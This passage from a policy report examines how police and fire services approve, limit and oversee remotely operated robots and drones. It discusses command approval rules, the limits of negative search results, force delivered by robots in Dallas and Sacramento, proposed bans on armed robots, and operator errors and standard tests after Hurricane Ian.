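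An officer can translate only the information that reaches the command post, and the radio links and data systems that carry it from the robot can fail, as they did during the Hurricane Ian response in 2022.

### Central approval or discretion at the scene

Before the Los Angeles police can use their robot dog, the incident commander at the scene and the head of the Counter-Terrorism and Special Operations Bureau (or someone acting for the head) must both approve. The police used the robot four times between July 2024 and June 2025, with both approvals each time, according to the LAPD's *Quadruped Unmanned Ground Vehicle Yearly Inspection Report* (2025).

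A second approver is away from the noise of the scene and has no crew pressing for a decision. The same small group sees every request, so it can apply the rules consistently and leave a record for the council. It is hard to tell how much difference this made in practice, because the yearly report covers only the times the robot went in, not the refusals, and omits how long approval took.

The mission of 21 December 2024 shows a limit of such approval. Police asked to use the robot because a man wanted for an assault with a sword would not leave a flat full of debris. After getting permission, they found evidence that he might have climbed into the flat next door, so they sent the robot there instead. Its thermal camera indicated possible warmth under a pile of belongings in a closet, and the man came out during the search. The change probably made sense, but entering a neighbour's home affects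 someone who had nothing to do with the original request. The LAPD does not say whether the commanders approved the change separately.

The harm done by waiting for a second approval depends on the emergency. A five-minute phone call will rarely matter when a suspect has barricaded himself in a flat and may stay there for hours, but the same delay can be fatal for someone breathing smoke. The distant approver also knows less about the building and may simply agree with the scene commander, in which case the call adds delay but little oversight.

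Services can make some of these decisions in advance. Leo describes FDNY drones that go automatically to second-alarm fires, those serious enough to need reinforcements, and to larger ones. The department had also held a federal certificate to fly drones without a tether for a couple of years before City Hall gave it general permission to do so. That decision was slow, but officials had time to think, and crews did not have to repeat it at every fire.

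For searches and reconnaissance, rules set in advance, combined with discretion at the scene, seem best. Central approval is more useful when the robot will enter a private home when there is no urgent threat to life, or will do something that nobody considered when writing the rules. Permission to use force through a robot needs even stricter control.

Stopping a robot should need no approval from above. The operator, or a safety officer beside the machine, may see a danger that the commander cannot, and a mistaken halt usually does less harm than a collision. Redirecting the robot should be more restricted, because other crews may be relying on it to stay where it is. Brown and Mondo want everyone at the scene to work from a single plan, which the officer can change but others cannot quietly replace. Applied to robots, this would let several people order a stop, but only the commander or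 the officer in charge of the robot could redirect it.

### When the robot finds nothing

A commander can act on some robot findings without much worry. When a steam main leaked near Grand Central Station, an FDNY robot dog recorded heat and other data close to the leak. McNabb reports that the data helped responders find the exact source, so that repair crews could order the right parts. If the data had led them to the wrong section of pipe, the repair would have taken longer, but the crews would have discovered the mistake when they got there.

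If a robot reports no victims and the commander sends the rescuers elsewhere, anyone the search missed may not be found in time. How well the report supports the conclusion that nobody is there depends on how much of the space the robot saw and how likely its crew was to notice a person.

Suppose 100 similar flats have been damaged and 30 of them have one person inside. When a robot can view a whole flat, its crew spots a person there 80% of the time. The crew will find 24 people, miss 6, and tell the commander that it found no one in the other 76 flats. About 8% of those reports will be wrong. Now suppose a jammed door keeps the robot out of half of each flat, and people are equally likely to be in either half. The crew will find only 12 people, miss 18, and send the commander the same message about 88 flats, even though about 20% of them have someone inside.

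In September 2024, the Los Angeles police responded well when their robot dog could not finish a search. The robot opened a door and went down a narrow hallway, but then the camera on its gripper developed a fault and it couldn't open another door. The team used what the robot had seen to enter more safely with a police dog. Although the robot had found no one, they concluded that there were no suspects only after officers had finished the search.

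More sensors help only if they fail for different reasons. A second run with the same camera will probably miss the same person behind a wardrobe, while a dog or a microphone might detect someone the camera cannot see. Thermal cameras can find people in the dark, but they measure the heat of surfaces. A person under a mattress may not show up, and hot walls can hide someone in plain view. Diede's confidence in the RS3's thermal camera is reasonable for a victim lying in the open, but much less so for one under a fallen ceiling.

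Software can make a poor search look thorough. If a program marks people in the video, a screen with no marks may mean that it detected nobody or that dust has made the picture useless. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (2026) includes the requirement that a decision aid alert the operator when a situation is beyond its ability. A victim detector that met this requirement would report that it could not search the room, and the commander would keep the room on the list of places to search.

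The warning can also get lost as reports pass up the chain of command. An operator reports no one in the front half of the kitchen, the officer passes on that the kitchen is clear, and someone at the command post crosses off the ground floor. A crew may then skip a room that no one has searched, even though nobody lied. To guard against this, the commander can ask what the robot did not see each time it reports a negative result, before accepting that result. The commander can also use a different mark for spaces that only a robot has searched than for those that people have checked.

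How much certainty a commander should demand depends on what they will do next. A weak negative result may be enough for choosing which of two buildings to search first, because crews will still get to the other one, but it does not justify bringing in heavy machinery to clear the rubble.

### When people go in

A robot can show that a route is open, but not necessarily that it is safe for a person. A 33-kilogram robot dog may cross a damaged floor that would give way under a firefighter with breathing apparatus, who weighs at least three times as much. Clean air at the robot's height does not rule out a pocket of gas elsewhere in the room. The commander needs someone who understands the structure and someone who understands the gas, and the robot's data may give each of them only part of the information they need.

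Reducing one hazard can leave others in place. The inert gas flowing into the German reactor made an explosion less likely, but the upper floor could still collapse and the building still contained chemicals. When the researchers returned a year later, workers had reinforced parts of the structure.

The commander should also ask how old the robot's findings are and, if possible, leave the robot in place to keep watching while the crew enters.

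Finding someone alive makes the decision more urgent, but the first crew to arrive should not necessarily start lifting rubble. In Uncrewed Systems Technology's *Robin Murphy* (2025), Murphy explains that suddenly taking the weight off a trapped person can cause fatal shock and kidney failure unless they receive the right drugs at the right time. The commander therefore has to get medical staff and engineers to the site before anyone moves the rubble, and keep the robot beside the survivor so that these specialists can see the survivor's situation.

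## Who may authorise force through a robot

Police can hurt someone with an unarmed robot. For example, they can use a bomb-disposal robot to carry an explosive towards a person. A police service therefore has to decide who may order force through its robots, even if it bought them all to keep people safe.

In the United States, police may generally use deadly force only if they reasonably believe that someone poses an imminent threat of death or serious injury to them or to others. An officer steering a robot from behind a wall 50 metres away usually isn't in such danger, so the justification has to be danger to someone else, such as a hostage. Police may also argue that, without the robot, an officer would have to go in and face an armed suspect. The strength of that argument depends on whether anyone has to go in at all.

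### Dallas, 2016

US police first killed someone with a robot in July 2016, in Dallas, Texas. Micah Xavier Johnson had opened fire on officers as a protest against police brutality was ending, killing five of them and injuring nine other people. An hours-long standoff followed at El Centro College (Har and Lauer, 2022, *Police can now legally use killer robots*). After negotiations broke down, police sent a bomb-disposal robot carrying explosives into the alcove where Johnson was and detonated them.

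David Brown, then the city's police chief, later said publicly that he had authorised the plan, which his officers had improvised in about 20 minutes. He also said the other options would have put officers in grave danger. A grand jury declined to charge the officers, and Brown won wide praise for his handling of the standoff. But a grand jury considers only whether there is enough evidence to try someone for a crime, not whether police should have waited longer or whether someone outside the department should have had a say.

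Brown's reasoning relies on the danger to officers who would have had to go in. That danger was real, since Johnson had already shot more than a dozen people, but it is harder to judge whether anyone had to go in. Officers could have waited behind cover, though they would have stayed near a man who might shoot again. Har and Lauer do not report which options police compared, so it is hard to say whether the bomb was necessary or only the safest choice for the officers.

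### San Francisco's three ranks

San Francisco tried to settle the matter before an emergency. In 2022 a new California law required police to get local approval for military-style equipment, including robots they already owned. Aaron Peskin, a member of the city's elected Board of Supervisors, first proposed banning the police from using robots to exert force against any person. The police wanted to keep the option of using explosives to breach a barricade or disorient a suspect, and the board approved that option by 8 votes to 3 on 29 November.

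According to the San Francisco Police Department's *San Francisco Police Issue Statement Regarding the Use of Remote-Controlled Robots* (2022), only the chief of police, the assistant chief of operations or the deputy chief of special operations could authorise the use of a robot as a potentially deadly option, and only when lives were at stake. Har and Lauer add that officers first had to try other force or de-escalation, or conclude that other means would not subdue the suspect. The department ruled out arming the robots with firearms. It had a dozen working ground robots and had never used one to deliver explosives.

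Requiring such senior approval seems practical because a robot is rarely the fastest way to stop someone who is actively shooting. Officers need time to prepare the robot and attach the charge, and the robot then has to drive to the target. A robot is more likely to be useful in a long standoff like the one in Dallas, when there is time to telephone a deputy chief. But waiting is also most likely to be a real alternative in a long standoff, so the senior officer should ask what would happen if police did nothing for another hour.

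The policy was less clear about how serious the force was. The department classed the explosive charge as an intermediate level of force, or one level higher if it seriously injured or killed someone. An officer deciding whether to approve a charge cannot know which level will apply. Treating every charge near a person as deadly force would be safer.

In June 2018, police in Dixmont, Maine, meant to use a robot to deliver a small explosive that would knock down one outside wall of a house, but the blast collapsed the roof. The man inside survived, although he was shot twice after the explosion, and the state later settled his lawsuit over the explosives. In another Maine standoff, in April 2020, police used a small charge to blow a door off a house. The suspect came out and fired a weapon, and police shot him dead. A charge aimed at a building can also affect the person inside, so whoever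 approves it needs advice from someone who understands the structure, and a plan for what officers will do if the suspect comes out.

San Francisco's approval lasted about a week. The city revoked it after a public backlash, as Isaacs, Friedman and Heydari recount in *Regulating Police Robots*.

### Oakland and New York

Oakland's police dropped the idea of arming robots with shotguns after a similar backlash, but decided to equip them with pepper spray. An undated version of the Oakland Police Department's *Departmental General Order I-26* requires officers to get approval from an incident commander of at least lieutenant rank before using any robot. The New York City Police Department (NYPD) bans all force through its robots and lets a lower-ranking officer approve their use.

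| | San Francisco, 2022 (revoked) | Oakland | New York, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves | One of three senior officers, for potentially deadly force | The incident commander, a lieutenant or above, for any use | A supervisor from one of two specialist units, with no rank specified |
| Emergency exception | None in the department's statement | A lower-ranking incident commander may approve, then must seek higher approval as soon as practical | None, because the policies treat every use as an emergency |
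| Force allowed | Explosives, as a last resort to save lives | Pepper spray | None |
| Record of approval | Not covered in the statement | A notice for each use, and a report to the chief when a commander relies on the policy's "exigent circumstances" category | For larger robots, a log naming the operator and the person who approved |

The rank of the authorising officer roughly matches the harm at stake. A New York supervisor decides only whether to send in a camera, a loudspeaker or a robot arm, so requiring a chief's approval would add delay for little benefit. An Oakland lieutenant may decide whether to send in a robot that can spray someone.

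Oakland's wide emergency exception applies when a reasonable person would think action necessary to prevent physical harm, the destruction of evidence or a suspect's escape. That seems reasonable for a robot that only looks around, but these grounds are a weaker reason to let a lower-ranking officer approve pepper spray, and the order does not clearly separate the two decisions. Officers may use the tool that breaks windows and punctures tyres only at the direction of command staff and with extreme caution. The order does not repeat that wording for the spray, although officers must follow the ordinary rules on force and use as little as necessary. They also need approval from a supervisor or commander to use the spray on a crowd.

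Another Oakland tool, the disrupter, is bomb-disposal equipment that may differ little from a gun. It fires a blank shotgun cartridge and water to open locked doors or break up suspicious packages. It can also take a live round, which the order forbids. A second officer must check the barrel and confirm that the rounds are blanks, and nobody may use the disrupter as force against a person.

New York's police department (NYPD) has two policies titled *Remote Controlled Robots* (2026), both dated 4 February. One covers larger robots, including a robot dog made by Boston Dynamics. The other covers "Throwbots", which weigh about 600 grams and can be thrown through a window by officers. Both policies prohibit weapons, "offensive or enforcement actions" and using a robot to immobilise a suspect.

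An arm on one of the larger robots can lift about 11 to 20 kilograms, enough to hurt someone. If a person complained that the robot had pushed them, investigators could find out from the log who had approved it. They would have no video from the robot itself, because the NYPD does not keep any.

### The magnet in Sacramento

In June 2026, a drone pulled a knife from a suspect's hand in Sacramento County. The drone carried no weapon and apparently hurt nobody, so the case is a useful test of what counts as force.

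Deputies had surrounded the house on 18 June while looking for a man wanted on parole who had reportedly been seen with a firearm, according to CBS News' *Sacramento County deputies use drone to disarm suspect in standoff*. DroneXL (2026), a drone news site, reports that when a drone found him in the garage, one of his hands was hidden under his body and deputies could not tell whether he was dead or lying in wait.

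NBC Palm Springs' *Drone Uses Magnet to Disarm Standoff Suspect* (2026) describes how the team improvised by taping a vehicle-recovery magnet to a small drone. The man did not resist when the drone took his knife. Sheriff Jim Cooper later said the man had probably overdosed after first talking to police. Bug's *Policija malenim dronom s magnetom razoružala osumnjičenika* reports Cooper's argument that the magnet had kept deputies from having to use force and might have saved a life. The head of a drone trade group joked that the deputies could have disarmed the man with a marshmallow, but congratulated them on a good use of the technology.

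The operation, which the sheriff's office called a nationwide first, was at most a first for drones. Isaacs and colleagues note that the Los Angeles County sheriff's department had already used a robot to disarm a barricaded hostage-taker in 2016.

The only reported injury in Sacramento came after the drone had taken the knife and the team had concluded that the man was in an altered state of consciousness and was not setting an ambush. A robot dog cleared debris, and deputies sent in a police dog, which bit him. They may still have been worried about the missing firearm. Even so, a robot operation that looks gentle on video can still lead to ordinary force a few minutes later.

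#### Who approved it

None of these accounts identifies who approved using the magnet. DroneXL notes that the sheriff's office did not say whether one pilot improvised the tactic or it was already established and backed by a policy.

The Sacramento County Sheriff's Office's *Annual Military Equipment Use Report for 2025* shows which rules might apply. The bomb squad commander or the incident commander decides on the use of ground robots. For drones, the report refers to a separate order, Policy 606, but does not reproduce it. It lists four drones of the model that carried the magnet and describes them as small indoor aircraft with a daytime camera.

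Under another rule in the report, the county's elected board must approve military equipment, which includes drones, before the office uses it "for a purpose, in a manner, or by a person" that the board has not already approved. The sheriff's office could argue that the board had approved drones for the broad purpose of improving public safety. A critic could reply that the report justifies drones by the view they give commanders and does not mention taking things from people. The critic's reading seems better, because the report lists moving and handling objects among the jobs of ground robots but not of drones.

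The board cannot reasonably be expected to meet while deputies wait outside a garage. An incident commander could approve an improvised use if it looked safer than the alternatives, then ask the board soon afterwards whether deputies may do it again. The general approval section of California's rule, as the sheriff's office describes it, has no such step for emergencies, which puts a commander who sees a safer option in an awkward position.

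### Where force begins

Existing and proposed rules would treat the magnet differently. Oakland's order bars officers from using a robot's arm as force on a person, but allows them to push or poke someone with it to get their attention, or to pull them out of danger. Officers may also use it to pick up a firearm if command staff direct them to. Taking a knife from someone's hand falls between these cases. New York's ban on enforcement actions would probably rule it out, since the purpose was to make an arrest safer.

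The Policing Project, a research centre at New York University's law school, proposes a stricter rule. A police robot should not intentionally touch a person without consent, push an object against them or block their way. The rule allows exceptions for protecting someone during a search and rescue, and for keeping people away from a hazard. A knife in the hand of a semi-conscious man is arguably a hazard to him, so even this rule might permit using the magnet.

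A better test may be whether the same act would count as force if an officer did it by hand. Isaacs and colleagues raise the broader possibility of applying the laws on officers' conduct to police robots. An officer uses force when wrenching a knife from a man's grip, but not when picking one up beside a sleeping man. By that test, using the magnet probably involved little or no force, because the man did not resist.

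But nobody knew that beforehand. The deputies thought the man might be waiting to attack, so they had to plan for him to be awake. If he had tightened his grip, the 377-gram drone might have failed to pull the knife free, or dragged the blade across his fingers. The commander should therefore have treated the plan as a possible use of force, even though it turned out to be very mild. The commander would also have needed to decide what the pilot should do if the man moved, such as back away at once.

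A weakness of the test is that the rules for officers often allow force because the officer is in danger, and a robot's operator usually isn't. If police applied those rules unchanged, an operator might claim the same right to self-defence as an officer standing in the garage. A rule for robots would need to exclude danger to the machine as a justification for force, because losing a drone that costs about $1,000 is not a reason to injure someone.

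### Would armed robots save lives?

Police who want the option of using force through a robot usually describe a rare emergency. San Francisco's chief, William Scott, argued that mass violence was becoming more common and that his department needed a way to save lives if it happened there. In such a case, a robot could stop an attacker without another officer dying in the attempt.

Others would rule out lethal weapons but allow milder ones. An officer at a safe distance might use a robot to release an irritant where an officer at the door would fire a gun. This is the best argument for a policy like Oakland's, but it holds only if officers would otherwise have fired, rather than kept talking. A person who has been pepper-sprayed may also need treatment, which is harder to give when officers have chosen not to enter the room.

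The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, expects police to use armed robots far more widely than they promise. It predicts that police with Taser-armed drones would fly them over protests and use them on people suspected of vandalism or petty theft. It also argues that officers will use force more readily if doing so feels like a video game, and that the person below may not hear the drone's commands.

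Distance could make police either more patient or quicker to use force. An officer who isn't in danger has less reason to fire in panic and more time to think, but also sees the person as a small figure on a screen and takes no personal risk by acting. Sacramento fits the first possibility, since deputies used the time to find a way to take the knife without anyone entering the garage. Dallas is harder to classify. Two incidents are too few to show which effect is stronger, and neither shows what would happen if robots with pepper spray became ordinary equipment.

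There is some evidence for both sides. Mark Lomax, a former head of the National Tactical Officers Association, recalls that after Dallas many people expected police robots to start killing suspects within months, which did not happen. He also thinks police who need lethal force often have better options than a robot, because a bomb can hurt bystanders and damage buildings. However, John Lindsay-Poland, who monitors California's equipment law for the Quaker organisation American Friends Service Committee, found that many approved policies were vague about armed robots. Some departments may assume they already have permission.

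The Policing Project proposes a moratorium on police use of force through robots until researchers know more. It would stop police from putting weapons, mild or lethal, on robots for use against people, from using robots in ways reasonably likely to injure or kill, and from physically threatening people with them. The centre argues that force by robot is not a reasonable risk when police oversight is so weak and officers have so much protection from liability, and that too little research exists on how such robots affect people. A task force could study safety standards, public opinion and changes to the law before anyone lifted the ban.

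The centre also argues that police who want armed robots would benefit from rules, because if an armed robot hurt a bystander, the backlash could make police lose their unarmed robots too. This is plausible, because in 2021 the NYPD returned a leased, unarmed robot dog early after public criticism.

Under a moratorium, police could not use force through a robot even in the rare case where it was the only way to save someone. That drawback looks small on the evidence so far. According to the Policing Project, US police had not used lethal force by robot again since Dallas. A moratorium on milder weapons is harder to defend, because police might sometimes use a robot to spray someone instead of shooting them. But a city could allow a small, closely watched trial later, whereas taking the equipment back from police once they relied on it would be difficult.

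### What manufacturers have promised

In 2022 Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics, Unitree and others signed an open letter pledging not to weaponise their robots, according to the law firm Mintz's article *Massachusetts Advances Framework for Responsible Use of Robotics*. The pledge has some practical effect because these companies make many of the robots that police might want to arm, and a company that keeps it won't design a gun mount or help a customer fit one.

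But a pledge binds only the companies that sign it. Isaacs and colleagues note that Ghost Robotics, another manufacturer, has demonstrated a robot with a firearm. Customers can also alter a robot after they buy it, as the Dallas police did with explosives and the Sacramento deputies with a magnet and tape. DJI, the Chinese company that made the Sacramento drone, opposes arming its products, but its policy may not cover a magnet, since a magnet isn't a weapon.

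Companies can also change their position on weapons. DroneXL reports that four days before the Sacramento standoff, Adam Bry, chief executive of the American drone maker Skydio, backed away from the company's pledge against them. Bry was answering a question about military drones, but Skydio also supplies many police forces. EFF concludes that whether US police arm their drones currently depends more on companies' ethics than on laws.

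### Bills to ban armed robots

Both chambers of California's legislature unanimously passed such a bill, Assembly Bill 2681, which resembled the later Massachusetts proposal, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 22 September 2024. According to Mintz's summary, Newsom considered the bill too restrictive because it would have limited beneficial police uses of robots and kept agencies from using robotic force in some circumstances. His objection about beneficial uses is fair if a ban is broad enough to cover bomb disposal, but lawmakers can fix that with an exemption. His objection about robotic force is to the bill's purpose, and any exemption that resolved it would give police the power the bill was meant to withhold.

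The Massachusetts House of Representatives' *An Act relative to civil rights and technology* (2026), known as H.5444, is an attempt to write the exemptions more carefully. It would criminalise knowingly making, modifying, selling, transferring, possessing or operating a robot carrying a weapon, with at least 18 months in prison for a first offence. Weapons include chemical irritants, so Oakland's pepper-spray robot would be illegal in Massachusetts. The bill would also ban both officials and private citizens from using a robot to threaten a crime, criminally harass someone or physically restrain them.

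The US military, the state's National Guard and defence companies under contract would be exempt, and the attorney general could grant waivers for some other uses, such as education. Police could use an armed robot to destroy or defuse explosives, or to destroy property when there is an imminent threat of death or serious injury. They would need a warrant wherever an officer would need one to enter, and would have to report each use. People harmed by a violation could sue.

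Young, in *Mass. House approves \`weaponized' drone bill*, describes the police exemption as covering "imminent threats", but the bill's text is narrower. It would not allow police to aim an explosive at a person, as they did in Dallas, but it might allow them to blow a hole in the wall beside someone, as police tried to do in Dixmont. Lawmakers could close most of this gap by treating an explosive charge as force against a person whenever anyone is close enough to be injured.

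The text also has a smaller flaw. Clause (iii), the training exemption, lets police train for the uses in clauses "(ii) and (iii)", so it refers to itself and leaves out bomb disposal, which is in clause (i). The drafters presumably meant (i) and (ii). As written, a bomb squad could use a disrupter on a real bomb but might not be allowed to practise with it.

H.5444 also doesn't say which officer may approve the uses it permits. It leaves the details to regulations from the state's secretary of public safety. A department could let a sergeant approve a breaching charge unless those regulations required someone more senior.

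#### What happened to the Massachusetts bill

The House passed H.5444 by 155 votes to 1 on 20 May 2026. Boston Dynamics and the American Civil Liberties Union had helped shape the bill, and a State House reporter interviewed in NEPM's *Massachusetts lawmakers serve up immigrant shields, killer bots & $63B 'eggless omelets'* (2026) expected it to pass the Senate fairly easily. The Senate had added a similar ban to an economic development bill in July 2024, according to the Office of Senator Michael Moore's *Senate Approves $2.86 Billion to Boost Life Sciences, Climate Tech, A.I*, but negotiators left it out of the final version.

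The Senate did not vote on H.5444 before the usual deadline of 31 July. At the end of August, the legislative tracker LegiScan still listed the bill with the Senate's budget committee, which had received it on 21 May (*MA H5444*, 2026). *July 31 isn't the hard deadline anymore* (Healy, 2026) explains that new rules let legislators hold formal sessions after July for bills in conference committees, which reconcile House and Senate versions. H.5444 had no Senate version to reconcile, so it could then pass only in an informal session or as part of another bill. Otherwise, supporters would have to file it again in the next two-year session, which starts in January 2027.

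#### New York City's proposal

In New York, council member Jennifer Gutiérrez introduced a bill on 30 April 2026 that covers only the city's police. According to intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 871* (2026), it would ban police from using, or threatening to use, an armed robot. It would also ban them from using any robot in a way substantially likely to cause physical injury, which would include striking someone with an unarmed robot's arm. In early May the bill was with the council's public safety committee.

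The NYPD's own policies already rule out weapons on these robots, but the department wrote those policies and can describe additional uses in an addendum. If the council passed the bill, the police could no longer lift the ban by themselves.

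## How training and checking routines make oversight real or empty

Rules for robots work only if people follow them, and even experienced crews with clear instructions may fail to do so. After Hurricane Ian hit Florida in September 2022, drone squads from fire services, police forces, universities and the insurance industry photographed the damage for incident commanders. Murphy, Manzini and Peres, in *Analysis Of Human Errors In Small Uncrewed Aerial Systems* (2024), counted 51 human errors in the squads' first 34 missions. Only three missions had no recorded error, and four missions produced nothing that commanders could use.

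### What went wrong after Hurricane Ian

None of the errors damaged a drone, and most concerned the pictures. Commanders had asked for video of damaged structures and for maps that software assembles from many photographs. A mission succeeded only if these arrived on time in a usable form. On 27 missions, squads handed over files with the wrong names or format, and someone had to work out what each file showed and rename it. Most squads came back at about the same time, so the backlog delayed pictures that commanders needed for their evening planning.

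Murphy and Manzini did this renaming themselves, as the task force's data managers. They noted in a spreadsheet what was wrong with each delivery. Some squads reported problems unprompted, and others mentioned them in conversation in the evening. The researchers later coded each error by effect (a delay or a failed mission), activity (following a procedure or handling the drone, which includes steering it and choosing its settings) and stage (set-up, flight or after landing).

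| Day | Missions | Procedural errors | Errors in handling the drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 September | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| 30 September | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| 1 October | 14 | 16 | 4 |
| 2 October | 9 | 13 | 3 |
| Total | 34 | 35 | 16 |

More training may not solve this problem. Every squad had been taught these procedures in an exercise or a real deployment within the previous 12 months. The task force leader reviewed them at the start, and each assignment came with a slip of paper showing the required format. The squads still mishandled the data from almost every mission. Murphy and colleagues think they went back to the habits of their own agencies, which each label and deliver data differently. For example, a crew that normally streams live video of a building fire may never need to check a recording before leaving.

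Procedural errors rose from fewer than one per mission on the first day to 1.4 on the fourth, although practice should have reduced them. Murphy and colleagues suggest fatigue as a possible reason. But police squads made none of the recorded errors on the first two days and 16 of the 20 on the third, so part of the rise may be because different squads were flying. The paper doesn't give the number of missions each type of agency flew, which would help separate the two explanations.

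### What the logs could not show

A log can record that a file has the wrong name, but not why. One pilot may have forgotten the format, another may never have understood it, and a third may have thought it a waste of time. Each would need a different remedy. Murphy and Manzini tried asking pilots when they were only waiting for their files to copy, but pilots complained to the task force leader that the questions wasted their time.

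The logs also covered only problems that affected the data. They list three errors during flight, but a near miss with a power line would not show up in the photographs, so the low number is weak evidence that the flying was safe.

The total also depends heavily on what counts as an error. *Quantitative Data Analysis* (2023), an earlier paper by Manzini, Murphy and Merrick on the same deployment, listed only two failures by operators. One squad surveyed the Fort Myers pier without being asked. Another tried to collect mapping data without knowing how, and filmed video by hand instead of photographing the ground from directly above. Both cases seem to be among the 51 errors counted later, most of which are wrong file names and settings that the earlier paper did not count.

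Three of the four mission failures began with a software bug. The program flew the drone along the right path and took photographs at the right intervals, but after take-off it tilted the camera away from straight down. Murphy and colleagues code all three cases as human error. In one passage they describe the error as the squads' failure to fly again with different software, and in another as their failure to notice the tilt, which was obvious on the pilot's display. The paper's tables list these errors under the set-up stage, although the camera moved only after take-off.

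How a failure is described affects the remedy. A pilot who didn't notice the tilt needs to look at the camera picture during the flight. A pilot who noticed but didn't fly again may have lacked time or not known how to use the other program. A better set-up checklist might not have helped either pilot. The count of human errors also leaves out whoever wrote the faulty software. If the three cases count as software failures, human error alone stopped one of the 34 missions. On that mission, the squad forgot to start recording and didn't notice after landing that it had no data.

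Murphy and colleagues are still right to worry about supervision. The pilots had evidence of the tilted camera on their screens and could have landed the drone, but the camera stayed tilted for a whole flight. The paper suggests that they may have assumed everything was working because the navigation was. Each failure left commanders without a day's information about a large area they urgently wanted to see.

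### Normal and abnormal conditions

*Best Practices to Reduce Fatigue in Small Uncrewed Aerial Systems Pilots* (2023), by Peres, Murphy and their colleague Ranjana Mehta, describes an overnight disaster simulation. Skill errors in delivering drone data increased during the exercise. After Hurricane Ian, errors in handling the drone became less frequent, while procedural errors became more frequent. The paper doesn't give the number of participants in the exercise, so it can't show which kind of error tired crews are more likely to make.

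Tiredness is only one way a disaster differs from an ordinary day. Murphy, in *Humans and Robots in Off-Normal Applications and Emergencies* (2019), lists five things that can change: the robot, the mission, the robot's workspace, the people, and the people's workspace. Any of these changes can demand extra attention, but people in an emergency have less to give because they are short of sleep and worried about the consequences. Errors become more likely when the demands exceed what people can manage.

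Murphy's example is a night flight at the Kilauea volcano in Hawaii in May 2018. The drone had a new thermal camera, and the pilot had not flown that model for over a month. He or she had to take off from a small clearing among power lines that were hard to see. The crew worked in gas masks near deafening explosions. Only the survey itself was routine. The crew completed it after a fault on the first flight and magnetic interference on the second. A commander who knew only that an experienced pilot was doing a routine survey would have badly underestimated the risk.

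Two nights later, a drone failed to record any usable pictures on its first two attempts at a mapping flight. The crew succeeded on the third after checking every step more carefully. The next day, a drone hovered instead of climbing because nobody had changed an altitude limit left over from a flight on the mainland. Murphy attributes both problems to lack of sleep, reasoning that nothing else had changed. This explanation is less convincing for the altitude limit, because the drone had moved to a place that needed a different setting, and a rested pilot could also have forgotten to change it.

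Murphy studied two disasters, too few to show how much each change adds to the risk. But a commander can use the list before a mission to count what is unfamiliar and remove what they can. Murphy recommends avoiding new equipment and software updates during a deployment. During Hurricane Harvey, a drone manufacturer issued a compulsory update that contained a dangerous bug. If a new sensor or type of mission is unavoidable, Peres and Murphy would assign it to the most experienced pilots after a written risk assessment.

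### Standard tests for robot and operator

A service can find out before a disaster what its robots and operators can do together. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) develops tests for this, and ASTM publishes them as standards. By 2014, there were 15 standard tests and more than two dozen prototype tests for ground, air and water robots, according to NIST's *FDNY Says 'Thanks' to NIST Engineers*.

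In a typical trial, a ground robot crosses the same obstacle repeatedly. The obstacle might be a staircase, a gap or a floor of uneven blocks, built to fixed dimensions so that services in different cities can compare results. The operator sits where they can't see or hear the robot, and drives it using its own screen and controls. A test administrator counts the successful crossings and records the time. In the drone tests, the pilot has to line up the camera with targets that sit at the bottom of buckets and are fully visible only from the right position.

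The score reflects the robot and operator together. A capable robot will score badly if its screen is confusing or its operator is a beginner. The service can find out which is the problem by having an expert repeat the test with the same robot.

Repeated trials also tell a service more than a sales demonstration, which may show only one success. A robot that climbs the stairs 80% of the time has only about an 11% chance of doing so ten times in a row, so ten straight successes are fairly good evidence that its success rate is higher than 80%. To be equally confident that the rate is above 90%, the service needs 21 successes in a row. Even then, the result applies only to similar stairs and operators, so a test on a dry staircase doesn't show how the robot would perform on a burning one.

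New York's fire department used NIST's tests to refine its requirements, compare robots and check that the one it bought met its specifications. According to SuperDroid Robots' *FDNY Custom Built LT-F Robot*, the department chose the company's robot after an exercise in West Virginia that included collapsed structures, then asked the company to put it through the tests. The company saw weaknesses during the tests and built an improved version.

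But the department found the SuperDroid robots it bought in 2014 too cumbersome and later turned to Spot, as IoT World Today's *Spot the Firefighter* reports. A robot can therefore do well on an obstacle course and still be awkward for a crew to use. PNNL's *Assessing Equipment for First Responders* describes a US government programme that tries to assess ease of use as well. The programme surveyed 22 ground robots and had emergency workers try three of them over four days, using them to search for victims and deal with a simulated chemical incident. The workers assessed the robots on 20 criteria, including video quality and ease of setup.

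Services can use the same tests for training. In April 2025, New York's fire department and NIST held a three-day workshop on drones and ground robots for other agencies, including small fire departments (Fire and Safety Journal Americas, *FDNY and NIST host ‘Train the Trainer’ event*, 2025). DRONERESPONDERS (2026), a non-profit programme for public-safety drone crews, now offers courses in administering NIST's drone tests. A small service with its own test administrator could test its crews more often.

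### What a certificate covers

A certificate shows that someone met a standard on a particular date. Bomb technicians in the United States qualify at the FBI's Hazardous Devices School in Alabama and must recertify every three years. Their certificate covers bomb disposal in general, and driving a robot is only part of that work.

The Federal Aviation Administration requires drone pilots who hold its standard certificate, known as Part 107, to complete online training every 24 months, according to AVweb's *Oregon Adds Public Drone Training Framework*. The training keeps their knowledge of aviation up to date, but a pilot could pass it without having flown since the last renewal.

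In July 2026, Oregon's aviation department published a more demanding template for public agencies. It adds practical flight tests, emergency drills, exercises in keeping clear of other aircraft, and checklists for deciding whether to launch. Agencies can adopt or change it as they like. A public-agency pilot commenting on AVweb's article asked what problem Oregon was trying to solve and warned against red tape.

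The drone crews at Hurricane Ian flew well but often chose the wrong settings or delivered unusable data, so a flight test would help only if it continued until someone had received the right pictures. Florida State University, which directed the Ian task force, has an exercise that includes this step. Its 2026 outline, *Exercise Objectives*, lists the transfer of data from drone teams to a central unit among the things tested.

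### Keeping a skill that people rarely use

New York's fire department has used its two robot dogs at only one or two real emergencies in about four years. ABC7 New York counted only the garage collapse up to February 2026, but in March McNabb also described the steam leak near Grand Central Station, without giving its date. The leak may have happened after ABC7's report, or ABC7 may not have counted it. Some of the robotics team's operators may never have driven a dog at a real incident.

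The garage collapse was an easy test of whether skills had faded. The robotics team was already training in a high-rise nearby when the call came and arrived in about 15 minutes, according to a transcript from the NYC Mayor's Office (2023). The robot fell over in a video of the operation but later located the remains of the employee who died, Futurism reports. A crew that had not used the robot for a month might have done worse.

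Operators can keep their skills by using the robot for ordinary jobs. Murphy argues that an emergency should not make trained, rested operators more likely to fail if the mission and the kind of place are familiar. A fire service could send its robot dog to inspect small gas leaks or damaged basements, even if a person could do the job.

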